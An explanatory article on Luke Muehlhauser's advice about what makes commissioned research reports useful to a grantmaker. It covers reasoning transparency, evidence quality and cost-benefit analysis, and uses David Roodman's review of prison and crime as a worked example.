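# Luke Muehlhauser's advice on what makes a research report useful to a grantmaker

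## Who wrote the advice, for whom, and what it says

Philanthropic funders often pay outside researchers to study a question before deciding where to put their money. The main reader of such a commissioned report is usually a grantmaker, who looks for possible grants, investigates them and recommends which to fund. In April 2022 Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at the US funder Open Philanthropy, published a short list of things that make a report more useful to him. He posted it under his username, lukeprog, on a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out from evidence and argument how to do the most good with their money and time.

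Muehlhauser wrote the list *Features that make a report especially helpful to me* (2022) for people and organisations he might commission work from, and thought others might find it useful too. He asks for the strongest evidence obtainable, cost-benefit analysis, clear signs of what each claim is based on, authors with training in forecasting, and criticism from outside experts.

### Muehlhauser and his employer

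Muehlhauser had written research reports for years before he began commissioning them. In 2011 the board of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies risks from advanced AI, asked him to become its executive director. In *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, Muehlhauser (2015) recalled being reluctant because he would have to leave a research post. In the same letter he announced that he would return to research on 1 June 2015, at the charity evaluator GiveWell. The staff page *Luke Muehlhauser* at his current employer, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also lists 2015 as the year he joined. The two accounts agree because Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017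 (GiveWell, 2017).

Muehlhauser started at Coefficient Giving as a research analyst and wrote long reports on treatments for insomnia, on carbohydrates and obesity, and on which animals are conscious. He now leads its grantmaking on AI governance as Managing Director, AI Governance & International Policy. Until 2026 he also ran its work on US AI policy, which he helped recruit Caleb Watney, co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, to take over. The funder announced Watney's arrival in July in *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), and Muehlhauser renamed his own team to reflect the split. Muehlhauser's team may still make some US grants, though the funder hopes Watney will eventually handle all of them. Watney's team is therefore probably the client for a report on US AI policy.

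The funder changed its name from Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. For most of its history its staff had worked mainly for Good Ventures, and outsiders took the two for the same thing. By early 2025, work with other donors had become a core part of the job. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) also explains that "Open" had partly stood for an unusual degree of transparency, which staff could not keep up as the organisation grew. In the early years they published notes from nearly every conversation they had with experts. Sharing their reasoning is still a priority, but no longer the centre of the organisation's identity. Calibration remains one of its four operating values, meaning that stated confidence should match results, so that claims given 70% turn out true about 70% of the time.

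### The shortage of analysis

Muehlhauser presented the 2022 list as a follow-up to "EA (effective altruism) needs consultancies", a longer post from June 2021. In that post, he wrote that Open Philanthropy and similar organisations could do a lot more if they had more analysis, but their needs changed too much for them to promise anyone a permanent job on a given subject. He also said that a poor hire could cost them a great deal, and that the movement had far more talented people looking for such work than it had jobs to offer.

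Companies and governments handle the same problem by buying services from outside firms. Muehlhauser's examples include RAND and McKinsey. One client's demand may rise and fall quickly, but the combined demand of many clients is steady enough to keep a full-time staff employed, and the staff can do useful but less urgent work between requests. He thought such firms could sell analyses, one-off projects, ongoing services, or the loan of a staff member for a few months.

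He saw the clearest demand for analysis. He guessed that Open Philanthropy alone would want more of it than anyone could supply for the foreseeable future. He expected this to hold even if Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that already took such commissions, grew as fast as it could and several equally good imitators appeared within a couple of years. He said he would probably want enough work on AI governance alone to occupy more than ten full-time staff at Rethink Priorities, if the quality held up.

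Rethink Priorities was his model for the new firms. It had already written for Open Philanthropy on subjects including animal consciousness, lead exposure, charter cities and the redistribution of farmland, and he reported that the funder had found the work good enough to use. He was less hopeful about requests for proposals, in which a funder advertises a topic and researchers apply. The funder often has to build a new relationship for every project and knows less about what the applicant can do, and an applicant who does not expect repeat business has less reason to please the funder. He also did not think that a group such as GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, filled the need, because its researchers generally did not take requests from clients and typically wrote for academic publication.

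His modest evidence for the demand came from his own experience, a poll of colleagues and remarks from people at a few other organisations. He joked that he would have liked to hire a consultancy to do the market research. He also said the plan could fail if the new firms charged a lot for generic advice and smart slides, or knew too little about a client's aims to produce anything useful.

He argued that some of the work needed people from within the movement, because it depended on habits of reasoning that he found far more common there than elsewhere. His examples included stating confidence in a calibrated way, showing one's reasoning, and being rigorous while drawing on any kind of evidence. Ten months after urging people to start selling analysis, he repeated much of this in the list of features, which described the analysis he wanted to buy.

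### The five features

In Muehlhauser's order, the features are:

1. The strongest forms of evidence available on the question. He grants that this is often out of reach, since funders generally cannot run randomised trials in geopolitics and big companies will not share much of their private data, but before commissioning a report he would typically want to know what the best possible evidence would be and what it would cost to get.
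2. Thoughtful cost-benefit analysis, where it is relevant. This means comparing what an action would cost with what it would achieve, and he gives it a single line without explanation.
3. Strong reasoning transparency, which is writing that lets readers tell how far to change their views, by showing what each claim rests on and how sure the author is. He thinks that in most cases this might be the most important feature, especially as many questions allow only one to three types of evidence, all of them weak.
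4. Authors and other major contributors with special training in calibration and forecasting. He expects the training to help them "speak our language" of numerical probabilities, and perhaps to make the report more accurate.
5. External reviews of the nearly final report, possibly from experts in different specialities who disagree with one another about the subject.

Muehlhauser writes in his own voice so that he doesn't have to represent Open Philanthropy, though he thinks much of the list is probably true of the organisation in general. He warns that for many projects, some of the features will not apply, will not be feasible or, most often, will not be worth the resources they take, especially time, so the list is not a set of requirements for every report.

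Muehlhauser offers to pay for several of these features. When he has little history with a report's producers, he would like to pay for what he calls a pretty "extreme" degree of reasoning transparency, with a note on the support for nearly every important claim and numerical probabilities for dozens or hundreds of them. Few authors have practice giving such probabilities, so he is often willing to fund a forecasting company, such as Good Judgment, Metaculus or Hypermind, to supply some of them. He is typically happy to pay for the authors' training as well. He thinks outside review should be fairly easy to arrange if the reviewers' fees are large enough, though he does not say who pays them. The funder and the researchers should settle all of this when they agree on a budget, because a researcher who adds these features unasked may spend weeks on something the client did not think worth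 the money.

Muehlhauser wrote guidance on reasoning transparency for Open Philanthropy in 2017. Two of his top three recommendations there are to open a report with a summary of its main conclusions and to point out which considerations matter most to those conclusions. The 2022 post does not repeat this advice, but the third entry in its list links to the guidance.

### The reports he holds up as models

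Muehlhauser counts GiveWell's reports on particular kinds of aid programme, and its reviews of the charities it rates highest, among the strongest examples he has seen. He also includes evidence reviews by the researcher David Roodman on microfinance, alcohol taxes and whether imprisonment reduces crime.

He then gives a longer list of other examples:

- the most developed topic articles by Our World in Data, a website of statistics on global problems, such as those on COVID-19, population growth, life expectancy and extreme poverty;
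- Open Philanthropy reports that are more speculative or less thorough than Roodman's, including several on the future of AI and Muehlhauser's own on animal consciousness, in which appendices and endnotes make up 83% of the words;
- a few reports by Rethink Priorities, on farmland redistribution, charter cities, lead exposure and the risks from nuclear weapons;
- some of the systematic reviews from Cochrane and Campbell, two networks of researchers who collect and assess all the studies on a question, in medicine and in social policy respectively.

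Muehlhauser does not say which of the five features each example has, so a reader cannot tell from the examples how much weight he gives each feature. The strongest examples also come from sources with ties to Open Philanthropy. GiveWell helped to create it, and Roodman wrote most of his reviews for it. The examples show what this funder's staff had learned to like, which a researcher hoping to work for them needs to know, but they are weak evidence about what other funders want. Some of the difference between Roodman's reviews and the speculative reports may come from their subjects rather than the care the authors took, because the future of AI lacks the large bodies of studies that exist on anti-malaria nets and prison sentences.

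### How scarce grantmakers' time is in 2026

Such reports have a small audience, at least in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced AI. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend grants in the field. He had just left Muehlhauser's team after two and a half years. He says the estimate took him 20 minutes and that he has low confidence in it. Including programme leaders and advisers raises it to perhaps 70 to 90. By his account, these people directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and he expected the total to pass a billion in 2026. While at the funder, he regularly saw plausibly good proposals fail or wait too long, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

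Muehlhauser made the same complaint in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026). He wrote that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would likely direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At 2,000 working hours a year, the lower figure comes to $15,000 an hour. Even though grantmakers spend many of those hours on other things, an afternoon spent working out where a report's numbers came from is a significant loss of time at that rate.

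The amount of money is likely to grow. The seven co-founders of Anthropic, the AI company that went public in November 2026, say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) adds that many employees cannot sell or donate most of their stock until the spring, and that it is unclear which causes the new donors will choose. In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, Brooks (2026) also expects billions in new funding for AI safety and too few grantmakers to spend it well.

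These sources all have some stake in the matter. Muehlhauser was recruiting, Hazell was moving to another funder, and Brooks was launching a database meant to ease the shortage. Some commenters on Muehlhauser's post were unconvinced. One estimated that roughly 1,400 people work in AI safety and that there are about 50 grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker. If an average organisation has ten staff, that is about three grants per grantmaker, and many of those would be renewals that need little study. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the comparison should instead count the people who could be working in the field if somebody funded them. The grantmaker added that finding founders and helping them start new organisations takes far more time than judging applications. The first commenter did not find this very convincing.

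The reply explains how a shortage can exist alongside a low ratio, since most of the labour goes into grants that nobody has applied for. But the size of the shortage also depends on how much a funder insists on knowing before it pays. Another commenter asked why Coefficient Giving did not investigate each grant less thoroughly. Someone answered that their impression was that AI safety grantmakers were already investigating less thoroughly than a year before.

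## Choosing the evidence and serving the decision

Before he commissions a report, Muehlhauser asks what the best possible evidence would be and how much it would cost. The funder can then pay for that evidence, settle for something cheaper, or decide that the evidence it can afford is too weak to justify a report.

In geopolitics, money alone cannot buy the best kind of evidence, because a randomised trial needs many similar cases and someone with the power to assign them by lottery. Nobody can impose export controls on a random half of the world's governments, and only a handful of past cases resemble any one crisis. Companies also guard their data for commercial reasons, and a bigger research budget does little to change that.

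Researchers on crime and punishment have much better evidence. David Roodman's review of it, one of the reports Muehlhauser holds up as a model, is a good example of how much a researcher can do with good evidence.

### Roodman's review of prison and crime

Open Philanthropy was already funding efforts to reduce the US prison population when it asked Roodman to find out whether doing so would raise crime. Roodman (2017) writes in *Reasonable Doubt* that the staff were asking themselves, "what if we're wrong?" If having fewer prisoners meant a lot more crime, the funder would have had a reason to stop.

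The ideal evidence would come from courts that set sentences by lottery. Roodman (2017), in *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, found a few experiments close to this. In 1970, for example, California randomly chose prisoners to parole six months early. Within two years, 11.2% of them were back in prison, compared with 8.0% of those released on schedule. Such trials are rare, so he also accepted natural experiments, in which the system happens to split similar people into groups. Many courts assign defendants to judges more or less at random, and some judges are harsher than others. If the harsher judges' defendants go on to commit more crime, the longer sentences are the likely cause. He left out studies that merely compare people or places with longer and shorter sentences, because crime also affects sentencing.

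That gave him about three dozen studies. He then tried to get the original data and computer code, so that he could rerun the analyses himself. He managed it for eight, and each one typically took weeks. Some authors had posted their files or sent them on request, and he rebuilt other datasets from public records. Elsewhere the code had gone missing, confidentiality rules stood in the way, or the authors had more pressing things to do. He found significant problems in seven of the eight and substantially changed his reading of four. (The names in his conclusion do not quite add up. A study of drug defendants in Washington, DC, by Donald Green and Daniel Winik appears both as the one with minor problems and among the seven with significant ones.)

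One of the four concerned California's "Three Strikes" law, under which people with two convictions for serious or violent felonies faced 25 years to life for another felony. The economists Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok compared people who had two strikes with people who had been tried twice for such crimes but had one conviction reduced to a lesser offence. Police arrested the two-strike group about 15% less often after release, which suggested that the threat of a very long sentence deterred some crime.

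Roodman accepted this result in his early drafts. Roodman (2017) explains in *Deterrence Is De Minimis* that he looked more closely because his cost-benefit analysis needed a separate figure for each type of crime, since some crimes do far more harm than others. When he split the results by type, the drop was largely in drug arrests. He also found an apparent error in one of the paper's tables, which had obscured a difference between the groups: the two-strikers had fewer past arrests, averaging 7.57 against 8.53. The simplest explanation was that the two-strikers had been less involved in the drug trade all along.

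Two more of the four, one by Ilyana Kuziemko and one by Peter Ganong, used prison records from Georgia and found that people who served longer were less likely to return to prison. But prisoners released early spend longer on parole, when a missed appointment or a failed drug test can send them back to prison. Early release could therefore raise the number of returns without any extra crime. In the last of the four, David Abrams found that gun robberies fell after states lengthened sentences for crimes involving guns. When Roodman switched to monthly figures and raised the share of the population covered from 40% to 80%, he could no longer distinguish the fall from a decline already under way.

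Roodman concluded that longer sentences hardly deter crime. Imprisoning people does prevent crime outside prison while they are inside. He estimated that after California reduced its prison population in 2011, each year of imprisonment avoided led to about 6.7 more property crimes. But in most of the credible studies, people who had spent longer in prison committed more crime after release, enough to cancel out the crime prevented while they were inside. His best estimate was that locking up more people in the US had no net effect on crime, though he was not certain. He also warned that this did not mean a state could empty its prisons without more crime.

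Tabarrok, one of the economists whose work Roodman had checked, took it well. In *The Roodman replication* (2017), he wrote that his paper had replicated apart from the table error, and that Roodman had given it tougher scrutiny than the journal's reviewers did. Tabarrok disagreed with some of Roodman's conclusions but chose not to dispute them.

In *Do longer prison sentences reduce crime?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander agreed with Roodman that longer sentences deter very little, but found that only Roodman thought the harm after release was large enough to cancel out the crime that prison prevents. He traced the difference mainly to the weight Roodman gave to certain studies of randomly assigned judges, where the strongest evidence concerns short sentences. Someone can lose a job, a home and a marriage in a first year in prison, but an eleventh year changes much less. Alexander therefore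 suggested that Roodman might be right about short sentences and wrong about long ones. The Criminal Justice Legal Foundation, which favours tough sentencing, published a rival review in which Elizabeth Berger and Kent Scheidegger concluded that existing research does not show that longer sentences make people more likely to reoffend.

Both organisations had a side in the debate, and Roodman admitted that he might be biased. Still, Alexander found the weakest point in the review. By Roodman's account, only one of the studies he reran measured both the crime prison prevents and the crime that follows release in the same place, and his reanalysis of Ganong's data pointed the other way. Much of the remaining support for his estimate of zero comes from studies he could not check, and he had just concluded that readers should trust such studies less.

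### Weighing what an action would achieve

Roodman also worked out what would follow if he was wrong. He imagined a devil's advocate who accepts that long sentences deter some crime and denies that prison makes people more dangerous afterwards. He then estimated the monetary costs and benefits of one person spending one year less in prison.

The benefits of letting a prisoner out came to $92,000. He counted the roughly $31,000 per prisoner that it cost to run a prison, minus $5,000 for the food, housing and other services the prisoner would lose. He added $50,000 for a year of liberty, half the value he gave a year of life, and the rest was mostly earnings. The extra crime cost between $22,000 and $92,000, so letting people out roughly breaks even at the high figure. The low figure draws on what juries award to victims, and the high one on surveys that asked people what they would pay for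 10% less crime. He trusted the surveys less because most Americans do not know how much crime happens near them.

More than half of the benefit is the prisoner's own liberty, which some readers will not want to count. Alexander redid the calculation without the prisoner's losses and found that a year of prison saved society about $13,000, using a middle value of $44,000 for the crime prevented. He kept the old figure for prison costs so that all the prices came from the same period. With the more recent figure of about $60,000 and the same value for crime, the saving would disappear. Better data on crime would not settle whether a prisoner's liberty should count, but a funder can decide for itself if the report lists liberty separately, as Roodman's does.

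Most policy questions do not allow this much arithmetic. The only comment under the 2022 list came from a reader called Marcel D, who suggested a lighter method. Marcel D was tired of think-tank reports that spend about 80% of their length on the problem and then add a few recommendations with little analysis behind them. For each advantage that a writer claims for a proposal, Marcel D would ask:

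1. Would it happen anyway?
2. Is the plan feasible as described?
3. Would the plan, once carried out, produce the outcome?
4. How much does the outcome matter?

Suppose a report recommends that a funder spend $600,000 on a campaign for a national ban on lead paint, and claims that the ban would protect 10,000 children a year, or 100,000 over ten years, at $6 a child. But the health ministry already plans to bring in a ban in three years, so the campaign would make a difference only until then, for 30,000 children. Parliament has perhaps a 40% chance of passing an early ban as drafted, which reduces the expected number to 12,000. Half of those children would still get lead poisoning from paint already on their walls. That leaves 6,000 children at $100 each, about seventeen times the original price. Whether $100 is worth paying depends on how much the lead would have harmed each child and what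 else the funder could buy with the money.

The recommendation may still hold despite all this. The grantmaker can at least see which number to dispute, and will probably want to know where the 40% came from.

In *The COILS Framework for Decision Analysis*, a longer post on the same idea, Marcel D argues that any rebuttal of a claimed advantage must fall under one of these four questions. The questions also work for disadvantages, such as the cost of the ban to small paint makers. They provide no method for weighing disadvantages against advantages, and they may not reveal double counting, such as when a report lists savings of $1 billion a year and then counts the jobs created by those savings as a separate benefit. Marcel D adapted the method from school debating competitions and had received little feedback on it from non-debaters. The checklist is sensible, but there is no evidence that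 funders who use it make better grants.

### Fitting the work to the client

In his 2021 consultancy proposal, Muehlhauser warned that details which seem minor to a researcher can make good work essentially unusable to the client. He gave an example from legal advice. Lawyers often tell a client how to minimize every risk, but Open Philanthropy wanted to know how large each risk was so that it could decide which ones to take.

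His remedy is to call the client before starting and ask in detail what they need and why. A busy client may not agree to a call with a stranger, so he suggests first doing some sample work that is quick to assess and close enough to the client's needs to show that a conversation would be worth the time.

Jason Schukraft of Rethink Priorities did something like this when he wrote several reports on moral weight, which is how much one kind of animal's experiences matter compared with another's. The reports followed directly from open questions in Muehlhauser's 2017 report on consciousness, and Schukraft approached them from a similar perspective. Muehlhauser found the reports helpful and gave Rethink Priorities a grant for more. Anyone can read what a funder has published about its open questions, but a newcomer should not expect it to go so smoothly, because Open Philanthropy had already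 paid for Schukraft's first reports through an earlier grant that let Rethink Priorities choose some of its own projects.

In *Tips for conducting worldview investigations*, also from 2022, Muehlhauser wrote that the consciousness report helped Open Philanthropy decide to expand its animal welfare grants to fish. A funder considering spending money on fish has to take some view on whether fish can suffer.

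In the same post, he writes that he thinks the researchers likely to do well at this work are those who regularly discuss what is most important to analyse next and do not insist on following whatever interests them at the moment. They also limit their time on what he calls "rabbit holes", side questions that are unlikely to change the approximate answer.

Roodman made choices of this kind. For example, he did not rerun the studies of swift and certain punishment because they had too little to do with the effects of mass imprisonment. But a researcher can't always know beforehand which details matter. Splitting the Three Strikes results by type of crime must have seemed like a minor detail, but it removed one of his two main reasons for thinking that long sentences deter crime. A researcher tempted by a side question could ask whether a surprising answer would change the conclusion. The Three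 Strikes figures would have passed that test because they were used directly in the cost-benefit analysis.

### Whether short papers add much

Muehlhauser advises staying out of rabbit holes, but he still values long reports. *Tips for conducting worldview investigations* is about long reports that give a best-guess quantitative answer to a fundamental strategic question, such as how hard it will be to align advanced AI with human aims. In a footnote he wrote that one-off papers and blog posts of under 100 pages typically add little to strategic understanding, even when done well. He thought they could not be thorough enough to persuade him or solid enough for later work to build on, though they may help with narrower, tactical questions. He learned more from efforts that often took one to five years of full-time work.

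His main example was Saif Khan's series of papers on the supply chain for computer chips and what governments might do about it. Muehlhauser could not tell from the first paper, or even the first five, whether Khan was making real progress. Around the eighth paper, about two years in, he could see that Khan had investigated most of the key premises and most of what might defeat the argument, and had built a robust though still uncertain case for a particular set of policies.

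A commenter found the claim odd, because knowledge normally grows from short papers, each on a narrow point, which other researchers criticise and eventually combine. Khan's series seemed to be an example, since many of his early papers were short and he published them as he went. The commenter thought it better to start with small pieces, see which ones held up in public discussion, and decide later whether a long report was worth writing.

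Muehlhauser called this a fair question and agreed that progress could come in small steps, as it had with Khan. But he thought this almost never works when different authors build on one another's short papers. A single author or team carries the context from the earlier papers into the later ones, including much that they never wrote down.

This claim differs from the one in the footnote and is more plausible, because it concerns who does the work rather than how long the report is. The 100-page threshold was never very firm, since his own examples of worldview investigations include Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which is about 90 pages. Roodman's review gives some support to both sides. He could not have written it without dozens of shorter papers by other people, but peer review had missed serious problems in several of them, and they came to light only when one person worked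 through the whole set in a 134-page review.

Muehlhauser and the commenter had only personal impressions to go on, and Muehlhauser was writing about AI strategy, where hard evidence is scarce and a short paper can offer little support for its claims. A commissioned report on a narrower question may need far fewer than 100 pages. For large questions, publishing in pieces lets a client see the work early, and in the same post Muehlhauser tells researchers to share scrappy drafts. But a funder who had judged Khan's series on the first five papers might well have stopped paying before the eighth.

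## Showing what each claim rests on

In the invented lead paint campaign, parliament had perhaps a 40% chance of passing an early ban. A grantmaker should treat that number very differently if it came from a study of past votes than if it was a casual guess. Reasoning transparency, the third feature on Muehlhauser's list, is meant to let the reader tell which it was.

On 1 December 2017, Open Philanthropy published guidance by Luke Muehlhauser on how to show what supports each claim in a report (Muehlhauser 2017). He starts from the question he thinks readers bring to any analysis: "How should I update my view in response to this?" To answer it, a reader needs to know whether the author has presented the evidence fairly, how much they know about the field, what biases they may have and which shortcuts they took. The reader also needs to know how confident the author is in each substantive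 claim (one that matters to the conclusion and could be wrong), what supports it, and what would change the author's mind.

Scientists already do some of this in their papers by describing their methods, declaring conflicts of interest and sometimes sharing their data. But Muehlhauser complains that they often say little about how confident they are in one claim compared with another, and may cite an entire book without giving a page number.

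### The summary and the main considerations

Muehlhauser recommends opening with a summary of the key takeaways and linking each one to the section that argues for it. Readers rarely doubt every takeaway, and the links let them go straight to the arguments for the ones they do doubt.

He also wants authors to show early on which arguments or pieces of evidence matter most to their conclusions. One of his own reports, on carbohydrates and obesity, is his bad example, because he had not made clear that randomised trials played the largest part in his thinking. He thinks he did better in his report on behavioural treatments for insomnia, where he said that he relied almost entirely on such trials, and on three points in particular:

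- the trials that measured sleep objectively, at least a month later and against a neutral comparison, had found small or inconclusive effects;
- there seemed to be no high-quality trials that tested the treatments in conditions close to everyday practice;
- he had general reasons to distrust people's own reports of how well they sleep.

A reader who trusts such reports more than he does can see exactly where to disagree.

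### Degrees of confidence and kinds of support

His last main recommendation is that authors say how confident they are in their major claims and what support they have for them. For many claims, words such as "plausible", "likely" and "very likely" are enough. Readers understand these words differently, so a number is sometimes worth the extra effort.

In the insomnia report, Muehlhauser wrote that it "seems likely" that good sleep matters for performance and well-being. He meant that he put the probability above 50% but had not looked into the evidence. He called it "plausible" that one form of talking therapy was the most common behavioural treatment in clinics. Another one to three hours of research might have made him more confident, but the claim wasn't central to the report.

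Sometimes he used everyday language in the text and put a precise version in a footnote. For example, he wrote that he had found about 70 systematic reviews and thought the list was fairly complete. In the footnote, he said he was 70% confident that he had missed fewer than five, and defined which reviews counted based on their date and the number of trials they covered. A critic could prove the claim wrong by finding five more that met this definition.

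Muehlhauser lists seventeen kinds of support and adds that a claim may have several at once. Many of them differ in how closely the author examined the evidence and how well the author could judge it. An author may have carefully examined a study in their own field, or skimmed one they could barely assess. Other claims come from an expert whose opinion the author cannot evaluate, a vague impression after many conversations, or a source the author has forgotten but remembers trusting. A report on geopolitics that relied only on careful examination of strong studies would be very short, and Muehlhauser allows all of these kinds of support as long as the author says which apply.

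A few words can be enough to show what a claim rests on. Muehlhauser introduced a claim about the accuracy of wearable sleep monitors with "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", a phrase he says would rarely appear in a scientific paper. When he guessed that a large trial of insomnia treatments could cost $20 million to $50 million, he told readers that his cost figures came from vague memories of conversations and might be wrong by as much as a factor of ten. He also cites a review whose author admits spending less than an hour on it.

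Authors can also say what they believed before they started. Muehlhauser told readers of his report on animal consciousness that he already held its four key assumptions when he began. He came away more convinced of them, perhaps because the arguments were good and perhaps because of confirmation bias. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) similarly warns that its writers already had a public position on whether AI will rapidly improve itself. Because of this, they recruited some collaborators who did not share their expectations and reported the disagreements that followed.

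His secondary advice is to make checking easier:

- quote the relevant passage and give its page number, so that the reader doesn't have to search for it;
- share data and code, as Roodman did with 800 megabytes of files for his prison review;
- save archived copies of web pages, because links break;
- publish notes or transcripts of interviews where possible, though this often takes too much time and some experts will speak frankly only if they can stay anonymous.

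### A paragraph rewritten

The following paragraph is invented, and comes from the same imaginary report on lead paint:

> Lead is still common in household paint. Experts say that manufacturers can switch to safer pigments at little cost, and neighbouring countries have passed similar bans without difficulty. Parliament is likely to pass an early ban.

All of this might be true, but a grantmaker cannot tell how much to believe the last sentence, on which the campaign depends. The author first moves that sentence to the top and tries to say what "likely" means. The author's estimate turns out to be about 40%, which is too low to call likely.

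The author then asks what the estimate depends on. The prevalence of lead paint affects how much good a ban would do but has little to do with whether parliament will pass it, so that sentence belongs elsewhere in the report. The larger manufacturers' reaction matters much more to whether the ban passes.

Finally, the author adds the support for each claim. The "experts" were two people, one of whom sells lead-free pigment. The claim about neighbouring countries came from news reports, and the author never looked for countries where a ban had failed. The paragraph now reads:

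> We think an early ban has about a 40% chance of passing as drafted. The estimate depends mostly on whether the larger paint manufacturers oppose it. A former ministry official told us that switching pigments would cost manufacturers little, and so did a supplier of lead-free pigment, who would gain from a ban. We have not seen any manufacturer's accounts. Three neighbouring countries have passed similar bans, according to news reports, but we did not look for countries where one failed. We reached the 40% by judgement, without a formula.

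The new version is two and a half times as long and makes the campaign look weaker, although the author has done no new research. It also gives the grantmaker a next step, since calling one large manufacturer could change the estimate a lot.

### The extreme version

The version Muehlhauser offered to pay for in 2022 goes much further. Besides all the notes and probabilities, it might include long quotations from primary sources and many appendices with more detailed reasoning.

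He had described something similar in 2017, with GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for insecticide-treated bed nets, as his example. He counted 125 endnotes in the review, which generally contain the evidence itself, such as a quotation from a paper, a link to a spreadsheet or an extract from interview notes.

GiveWell (2017) built the review around a donor's questions: what the charity does, whether it works, what a dollar buys and whether the charity can use more money. Each question has a short answer in the summary and a longer one further down. For example, a net costs $4.22 to buy and deliver, or $4.02 without governments' in-kind contributions. The summary also lists major open questions, including whether mosquitoes have adapted to the insecticide since the best trials.

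GiveWell is just as specific about what it doesn't know. It had no figure for how many people in Ghana had nets before the charity's distribution there. It considered the follow-up surveys in one province of the Democratic Republic of Congo poorly done and of little use as evidence, and it had not yet seen the results of a survey in another. It also says it has not checked whether the charity received some data the charity was expecting.

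Muehlhauser's report on animal consciousness, *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* (2017), covers a subject with much weaker evidence. It is roughly 140,000 words long, with roughly 20,000 in the main text, and he warns readers not to mistake the length for expertise. Specialists disagree about which kinds of evidence bear on the question, so he looked at many fields, each "with the shallowness of a non-expert".

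Muehlhauser arranged his 140,000-word report so that people don't have to read all of it. Near the start, he summarizes his philosophical assumptions in one paragraph full of jargon and suggests that readers who can follow it might skip the next section. Readers who want only his conclusions can turn to section 4. Eight appendices contain the longer arguments, and a ninth collects smaller items, such as a list of questions on which specialists strongly disagree. He also lists what he considered doing but didn't have time for. He calls his probabilities "made-up" and hard to justify, and says it isn't clear what the funder should do based on them.

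In 2017 Muehlhauser advised most analysts, including those at his own employer, not to go as far as GiveWell in showing what their claims rest on, because it probably wouldn't be worth it. GiveWell has more reason than most to show everything, because it asks strangers to donate based on its public recommendations. An analyst writing for colleagues can answer their questions in person.

A commissioned report by an unfamiliar author is closer to GiveWell's situation. Suppose full notes for the lead paint report would take 80 hours at $75 an hour. The client would pay $6,000, or 1% of the $600,000 it might spend on the campaign. Catching one bad assumption in time would easily justify the expense. A client who has already received ten good reports from the same author would learn less from the notes, and might prefer to spend the money on another report.

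### Objections from readers

Several readers objected in comments on a copy of Muehlhauser's guidance on the Effective Altruism Forum. A mathematician among them found this style of writing comfortable but thought it unsuited to questions such as what gives life meaning or whether capitalism is the right framework for society. The mathematician argued that breaking a worldview into separate claims loses the connections between them and the larger picture.

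Another reader replied that it would still help to know whether someone writing about capitalism had done Nobel-winning research on it, surveyed 100 people or was speaking from personal experience. An author can say where a view comes from in one sentence, with little harm to the larger picture. But an author who has to attach a confidence level to every step still has a problem, because the appeal of a worldview may lie in how well the steps fit together.

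A third reader, who generally liked the practice, worried that it makes writing more work and may discourage people from exploring ideas. Muehlhauser had partly answered this by recommending the quick methods to most people, such as adding the four words "Supposedly (I haven't checked)." The more elaborate methods take time, and a researcher sharing an early draft should probably leave them until the client has seen whether the main idea is any good.

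The longest objection came from someone with about twenty years of posting on forums, who saw no point in authors' statements of their own confidence. To show why, the commenter wrote two such statements for the same comment, listing years of relevant study and experience in one and admitting to being tired, rushed and no expert in the other. The first could win readers over by making the writer look knowledgeable, and the second by making the writer look honest, but neither affects whether the argument is right. The commenter thought that readers who disagree should ask for sources and check them. Authors can also use citations to make a bad argument look rigorous, expecting nobody to check them.

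Muehlhauser said in the guidance that readers should not assume his predictions were well calibrated. He gave them to show readers what he was claiming and what support he thought he had. The objection is strong against remarks about how tired or experienced an author is, but weaker against a statement such as "we did not look for countries where one failed", which exposes a specific weakness that the reader can investigate. Whether to believe an author's estimate of 70% is harder to judge and depends on the author's record.

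### Reasons that experts cannot easily give

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who is not writing about Muehlhauser, raises a deeper problem in *Transparency is Surveillance*. He starts from Onora O'Neill's argument, in her 2002 lectures on trust, that people who must explain themselves in public often become less honest. An expert's real reasons may make no sense to outsiders, so the expert invents different ones to give them. Nguyen thinks experts may even start to do only what they can justify to non-experts.

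One of his examples is Charity Navigator, which for years rated charities largely by how little they spent on overheads. Donors could easily understand the measure, but charities competed for better ratings by cutting staff they needed. He makes a related argument about groups whose shared experience, such as living under a particular form of oppression, gives them an understanding they cannot fully explain to outsiders.

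Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes bias and corruption and is sometimes necessary. He worries mainly about experts who must answer to the general public, and expects less harm when experts explain themselves to other experts. A grantmaker falls somewhere between the public and a fellow expert. Someone who has watched a parliament for twenty years may be excellent at predicting which bills will pass, but might cite a weak study instead of their own judgment because a study is easier to footnote.

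Muehlhauser says that when authors cannot give much of their reasoning, the most transparent thing is to say so. In the consciousness report, he published a table comparing animals on four factors and told readers that he had not calculated his probabilities from it, as they might otherwise have assumed. He had used his intuition first, then thought about what seemed to be influencing it, and only then filled in the table.

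Permission to say that a claim rests on intuition only works if clients honour it. A researcher who wants another commission has little reason to write "this is my intuition" if the client marks down every claim without a citation.

Open Philanthropy had already stopped writing in detail about every grant, as Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the organisation, announced in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (Karnofsky, 2016). He had spent more than 70 hours on two posts about the risks of advanced AI, and they still gave only a broad outline of the funder's thinking. The general public offered few useful criticisms in response. On political subjects, publishing a grantee's plans could also help its opponents. Karnofsky preferred to avoid the word "transparency" because it suggested that the funder would explain everything.

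This was more than a year before the guidance, but the two are compatible, because Karnofsky was cutting back on what the funder told the public, and staff still wrote up grants for one another. A commissioned report can go to the client alone, which removes much of the political risk and leaves mainly the work of writing.

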